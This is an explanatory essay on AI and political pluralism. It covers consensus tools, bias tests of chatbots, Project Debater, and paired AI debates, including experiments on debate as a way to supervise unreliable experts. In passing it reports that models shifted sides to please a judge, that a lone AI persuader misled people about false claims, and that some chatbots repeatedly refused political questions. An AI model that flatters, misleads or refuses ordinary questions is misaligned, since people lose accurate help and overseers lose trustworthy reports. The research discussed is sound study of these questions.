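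*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own positions. A system card in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine gives participants no information and assumes they already know the subject. A group that shares a false belief could therefore agree on a false statement.

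*Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the machine with two methods that keep disagreement visible. The online platform Pol.is has people vote on one another's statements and maps the groups that emerge. Fish and colleagues' method selects a set of statements that represents participants' opinions proportionally. A council could use either method to learn what residents want, then use a consensus statement to find something they could all accept.

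### How chatbots measure up

In July 2025, President Trump ordered that AI systems from government contractors be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", which some Democrats feared would push AI to the right. Developers have since tuned their models against various neutrality tests, including their own, according to Stray and colleagues, who criticise OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic for giving too little detail about how their published tests work. They also say that all three tests measure only liberal or conservative slant in American politics, don't ask people to rate the answers, and don't define terms such as "balance" rigorously. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that people on each side would recognise their own views in the model's answers.

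In the *Washington Post* article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models more than two dozen political questions, limiting each answer to 30 words. He noted whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The table combines the figures reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

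| Model | Only left | Only right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | One answer | The rest |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Mediaite called Grok and Gemini the most balanced, but they were balanced in very different ways. Grok's left-leaning and right-leaning answers nearly cancelled out over the whole test, yet 73% of its answers gave only one side. A balanced average doesn't help someone who asks one question and gets a one-sided answer.

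Gemini's approach has its own risk. It was the only model to include an argument in favour when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so including both sides isn't always better. Schaul checked whether an argument was present, but not whether the answer showed how common a view was or how strong the evidence was.

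The word limit also makes the results hard to apply to ordinary use, as Anthropic told Schaul. Google and OpenAI said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. But Schaul asked each question five times and found that the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable.

A much larger test gave different results. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, gave six models 77 writing tasks on each of 107 policy proposals. They wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of every task, and so requested 148,302 texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each text on a five-point scale from wholly for the proposal to wholly against it, with a separate label for refusals.

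With the neutral wording, most of GPT's texts were balanced or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 proposals. Most of Grok's texts were wholly in favour on 50 proposals, and most of DeepSeek's were wholly in favour on 38. No model wrote mostly against any proposal, but the prompts may explain this. The researchers' English example of a neutral request is to write an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which is already a request for one side.

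OpenAI's model gave the most one-sided answers in Schaul's test and the most balanced ones in the Swedish test. The tests used different versions of the model and differed in language, length and kind of task. Neither result alone is a good basis for calling ChatGPT fair or unfair.

Bruinsma and colleagues scored each text from +2 (wholly for) to −2 (wholly against) and averaged the scores. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against:

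(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

Grok averaged −0.46, while the other five models averaged +0.83. Grok was also more conservative than the others on several questions about migration and crime. Its average looks like mild opposition, but 31 of the 74 texts argued only one side.

Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models showed no clear preference for any party. All six came out closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties weren't statistically significant. The method may also favour moderate parties. The researchers scored each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, but never 0. A model that wrote a perfectly balanced text on every issue would score 0 throughout, so it would come out closest to the party with the mildest positions. The labels are also provisional,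 because the researchers had not yet finished checking them against human judgements.

Neither test checked whether the facts were right. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and for Grok the figure was almost 52%.

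Refusing to answer avoids such errors and any obvious slant, but it doesn't represent anyone's view. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer questions from two political quizzes. Only 0.9% of the texts in the Swedish test were refusals, probably because the researchers asked for help with writing rather than for the model's own opinion.

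*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* finds that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user has revealed a belief. Bruinsma and colleagues sent each request without any earlier conversation, so their results may overstate how balanced the models are once a user has given an opinion.

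## Whether two opposing persuaders give a fair account

A single speech by Project Debater leaves out most of what the other side would say. But the software could argue for either side, so IBM could run it twice and let an audience hear both speeches, as it did at the Cambridge Union in 2019. The argument that this serves many viewpoints has four steps:

1. The machine can make a good case for either side of a motion.
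2. The best case for a side tells the audience what people on that side think.
3. Two equally persuasive speakers cancel each other's slant, because each has a reason to mention whatever the other leaves out.
4. An audience that hears both speeches therefore gets a fair account of the question.

### The tradition behind it

Mitchell traces the Cambridge format back to Protagoras, who taught Athenians to argue both sides of a question so that they could judge which was stronger. Cicero later called this arguing *in utramque partem*, and university debaters still do it when they speak for a side they didn't choose. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who don't know the other side's reasons have no good grounds for preferring their own opinion. He expected calm bystanders to benefit more from the clash of opinions than the partisans would.

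Courts also rely on opposing advocates, but they have safeguards that a public debate lacks. A judge can exclude misleading evidence, and in many countries prosecutors must give the defence any evidence that helps it. Project Debater, by contrast, collected its opponents' claims only to prepare replies. A criminal jury also chooses between two verdicts, while a town council can choose among dozens of preschool policies.

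According to Mitchell, IBM promised in 2018 to help people make well-informed decisions, and its publicity for the Cambridge debate went further by presenting the technology as a way for groups to "escape their filter bubbles", where people mostly meet opinions like their own.

The human speakers at Cambridge used both speeches. Sharmila Parmanand, who had Project Debater as both teammate and opponent, responded to the opposing speech's claim that AI reduces human error. She argued that this belief would make biased systems harder to deal with, because people assume that mathematics is fair. Sylvie Delacroix, on the other side, said the debate was really about "who we are, and who we want to become", which her machine teammate had barely addressed in its list of practical benefits.

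### Equal speeches from unequal material

The public had sent IBM similar numbers of arguments for and against the Cambridge motion, so Project Debater had plenty of material for both speeches. On another topic, a newspaper archive might contain 400 usable sentences for a preschool subsidy and only 12 against it. The second speech would then be short, and listeners could mistake a gap in the newspapers for a weak case. If the archive had 60 sentences against the subsidy instead, both speeches might fill their four minutes, and the audience would not know about the imbalance.

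Large language models don't run out of sentences in this way, but they may still argue better for one side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models 300 questions, each several times in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winners.

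All four models were more persuasive when they defended the side they had consistently chosen beforehand. The researchers call these choices "prior beliefs", though the test shows only that the models answered consistently. This result suggests that if one model gave both speeches, its preferred side would have an advantage.

When GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model for both sides, however, it usually rated those against the model's preferred side as clearer and more relevant. The researchers suggest a parallel with human liars, who often tell longer and more elaborate stories, but doubt how far the parallel applies to AI.

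A simpler explanation is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had the same preferences as the debaters. The four models shared many preferences, such as consistently putting obeying the law above keeping a promise. If the judge leaned the same way, it could have favoured that side even when the arguments for it were worse. Its decisions fit this explanation. When both sides wrote at the same time, it chose the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were debating. Some positions may also be easier to defend.

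The speakers may also differ in skill. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates in this experiment. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion tests, AI models changed opinions more than elite human debaters did. Using the same model for both sides removes the difference in skill, but the model may still favour one side.

Letting a model choose its side makes the account less fair. Carro and colleagues described a judge whose opinions conflicted with a model's own choice, then asked the model to choose a side to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour. An organiser who wants both views therefore has to assign the sides.

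### Speaking order

In some of the 2025 debates, the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before replying, and nobody answered the second speaker's final turn. Each pair of models debated 290 times in this format. If order had made no difference, the second speaker would have won about 145 times, and rarely more than about 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates.

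Other formats may favour whoever goes first. *When Order Matters* (2026) deals with a first-speaker bias in debates among several AI agents. An organiser therefore can't correct for order by always giving the weaker side the last word.

Project Debater spoke first in its contests with human champions, so its opponents had the last word in every round. This may have helped Harish Natarajan in 2019, but the evidence for a second-speaker advantage comes from an AI judge, and an audience of 700 people might react differently. Written debates can remedy this simply by having both sides write at the same time, without seeing each other's latest argument, and showing each side first to half the readers.

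### People with no speaker

In the earlier example, a town council consults 1,000 residents. A debate on the motion "We should subsidize preschool" could have one speaker for the 600 who want subsidies for every family and one for the 100 who want none, but no speaker for the 300 who want subsidies only for poor families.

Listeners may still learn the relevant facts from two opposing speakers. Suppose research found that preschool improves poor children's grades but makes little difference to richer children. The speaker for the subsidy would mention the poor children, and the speaker against it would mention the richer ones. An attentive listener could combine the two points and conclude that the council should help only poor families, but neither speaker would have much reason to suggest it.

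One side's case sometimes includes a compromise. In *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues*, Mibayashi, Urakawa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini write short debates as Japanese rap battles. In one about charging for ambulances, the rapper in favour of fees also proposed discounts and an exemption for real emergencies.

Six students each watched 20 of these debates, which lasted about a minute and a half each. They listed 254 opinions and discussion points beforehand and reported 247 new ones afterwards. This suggests that even a short debate can introduce people to arguments they hadn't considered. But there was no control group, so a plain list of arguments might have worked just as well.

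The students changed their position on the topic in 63 of 120 cases. In 21 of those 63 cases the student had been undecided, and in 19 of these the student ended up for or against the proposal. This is a good result if 90 seconds gave them what they needed to decide, but the two-sided format may also have encouraged them to pick a side too soon.

Adding more speakers could help represent the 300 residents, but several characters played by one model may not be very different. According to *When Debate Fails*, debaters built on the same model share its reasoning patterns and lack diverse perspectives. *Bias in the Mirror* (2024) cites a study by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which models' biases persisted through simulated political debates, even those with several parties.

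In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues had AI agents debate 131 moral dilemmas about relationships while varying the agents' age, gender, social class, ideology and other traits. These traits affected the agents' initial positions and the outcomes of the debates. Whoever writes the agents' character descriptions can therefore influence which view does well.

### Persuasive reasons and people's own reasons

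In 2019, Project Debater argued that subsidised preschool helps lower crime. This might win over a listener with no children, but it probably isn't why most parents want a preschool place. A speech can make a strong case for a policy but tell the audience little about why supporters want the policy. Mill saw a similar problem and wanted people to hear arguments from those who actually believe them.

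Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, compared the values that people and AI systems appeal to in debates. They took one human debate on each of 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions and had five AI systems debate the same topics. Software then estimated how much each argument appealed to each of ten basic values, such as security, tradition and achievement.

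To measure how widely a speaker's appeals were spread, the researchers used *entropy*:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of a speaker's turn that appeals to one value, and the formula sums over all ten values. H is 0 if the whole turn appeals to a single value, such as security, and rises as the speaker divides the turn more evenly among more values.

| | Human debates | AI debates |
|---|---|---|
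| Values appealed to in a debate, out of ten | 4.9 | 5.4 to 5.6 |
| Average entropy of one turn | 1.25 | 1.47 to 1.55 |
| Share of the human debate's top three values also in the top three | – | 57% to 67% |

The AI systems appealed to more values than the human debaters did, but concentrated less on any one of them. On the motion that love is a necessity for humanity, the human debaters appealed mainly to caring for other people and to human welfare in general. One AI system also appealed to pleasure, achievement, security and several other values.

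The researchers also asked 120 judges from university debating teams to rate the debates without knowing who had produced them. The judges rated GPT-5.4's values as slightly clearer than the human debaters' (6.0 out of 7, compared with 5.8). But in direct comparisons with AI debates, they judged the human debate more focused 74% of the time.

The AI debates shared only about two of the three leading values with the human debate on the same topic. Someone who cares about preschool mainly because of fairness might not recognise their view in a speech that also praises achievement, security and tradition. But two human debates on the same topic would probably differ too, and the study used only one per topic. Competitive debaters also argue for assigned sides, so the human debates may not reflect what believers would say either. A direct test would be to ask supporters of a policy whether the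 speech gave their own reasons.

### Whether opponents correct each other

The best evidence for using two opposing persuaders comes from factual questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged unfamiliar scientific and technical claims. One question was whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research.

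Participants chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Another group questioned a single copy, which argued for one of the statements whether or not that statement was true.

| What participants did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
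| Questioned a single persuader | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read debates and voted in groups, with confident votes counting more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

People who read a debate improved, while those who heard one persuader became more confident without becoming more accurate. This supports the idea that an opponent helps protect listeners from a misleading speaker.

Many people were still wrong after the improvement. The main debate group's final score of 57.6% could be chance, because guessing would be right half the time and the percentages suggest that the group had only about 92 people. It had also started about ten points lower than the group with one persuader, so it had more mistakes to correct. Group voting did better, but discussing the question after a debate didn't help, as accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

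Opposing persuaders are more useful if they supply evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story that they couldn't read but the debaters could. With human debaters, the judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they had only one human adviser. AI debaters did no better than a single AI adviser, at 78% against 80%. The AI debaters quoted the story less than half as densely as the human ones, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations.

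*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 paper on COVID-19 claims, describes an experiment with 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. Debate generally led to more accurate judgments than a single adviser did, but people with mainstream views benefited more than sceptics, for whom it mainly reduced overconfidence.

Replacing the human audience with a weaker AI model is less reliable. In the 2026 experiment, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger models probably knew many of the answers already, so they had little room to improve.

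When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate as judges, 25% of the judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. Minority judges who were right changed their answer more often than those who were wrong. A panel like this would be a poor way to preserve a minority view, even a correct one.

All of these accuracy tests used questions with a correct answer. They show that a debate can help people find that answer, but "Should we subsidise preschool?" also depends on what people value. Someone can learn more about what preschool achieves without learning what the town's residents want.

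### Whether people read the other side

Hearing both sides helps only if people pay attention to both. In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking to test whether AI debates reduce *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for information that fits what one already believes. Forty participants explored eight topics, including abortion and universal basic income. They explored half the topics with a search tool that listed arguments for and against, and the other half by reading a debate among several characters played by GPT-4.

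The researchers measured how long people looked at opposing arguments, adjusting for the number of characters on each side:

opposing share = (T_o / N_o) / (T_o / N_o + T_a / N_a)

T_o is the time a reader spent on characters who disagreed with them, and N_o is the number of those characters. T_a and N_a are the same for characters who agreed. If a reader spends 40 seconds on two opposing characters and 30 seconds on one who agrees, they spend 20 seconds per opposing character, and the opposing share is 20 / (20 + 30), or 0.4. A share below 0.5 means the reader favoured their own side.

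The debates didn't draw significantly more attention to opposing views than the search tool did, or lead people to change their minds more. People with a strong general tendency towards confirmation bias usually looked less at opposing arguments, but the debates weakened this pattern. The more familiar people were with a topic, the less the debates encouraged them to look at the other side.

The debate text was also less dense, so people may have needed less time to read it. The search tool presented both sides too, so the experiment didn't test how either format compares with a one-sided source. It suggests that a plain list of arguments can direct people's attention to the other side about as well as a staged debate.

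### When paired advocacy informs

Two opposing persuaders are most likely to inform an audience when the question has two answers and there is enough material on both. Somebody other than the speakers should assign the sides and balance the speaking order. The speakers should answer each other and cite evidence that listeners can check. A factual dispute between two explanations can meet these conditions. A debate about preschool can meet most of them if a council has already narrowed its choice to two plans, and the speeches would then be a good way to test the reasons for each.

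Under these conditions, the third step of the argument is partly right, because an opponent has a reason to expose a misleading claim. But both speakers may leave out the same point. For instance, each wants to sound confident, so neither has much reason to say that the research is too poor to settle the question.

An audience also can't learn from the speeches how common each view is. At Cambridge, the public's arguments split 570 to 511, and Project Debater gave each side five points. The system could still have produced two five-point speeches if the split had been 1,000 to 81. An organiser could announce the numbers beforehand, but they would describe only the people who chose to send in an argument. To find out what the whole town thinks, the council would need to survey a representative sample of residents.
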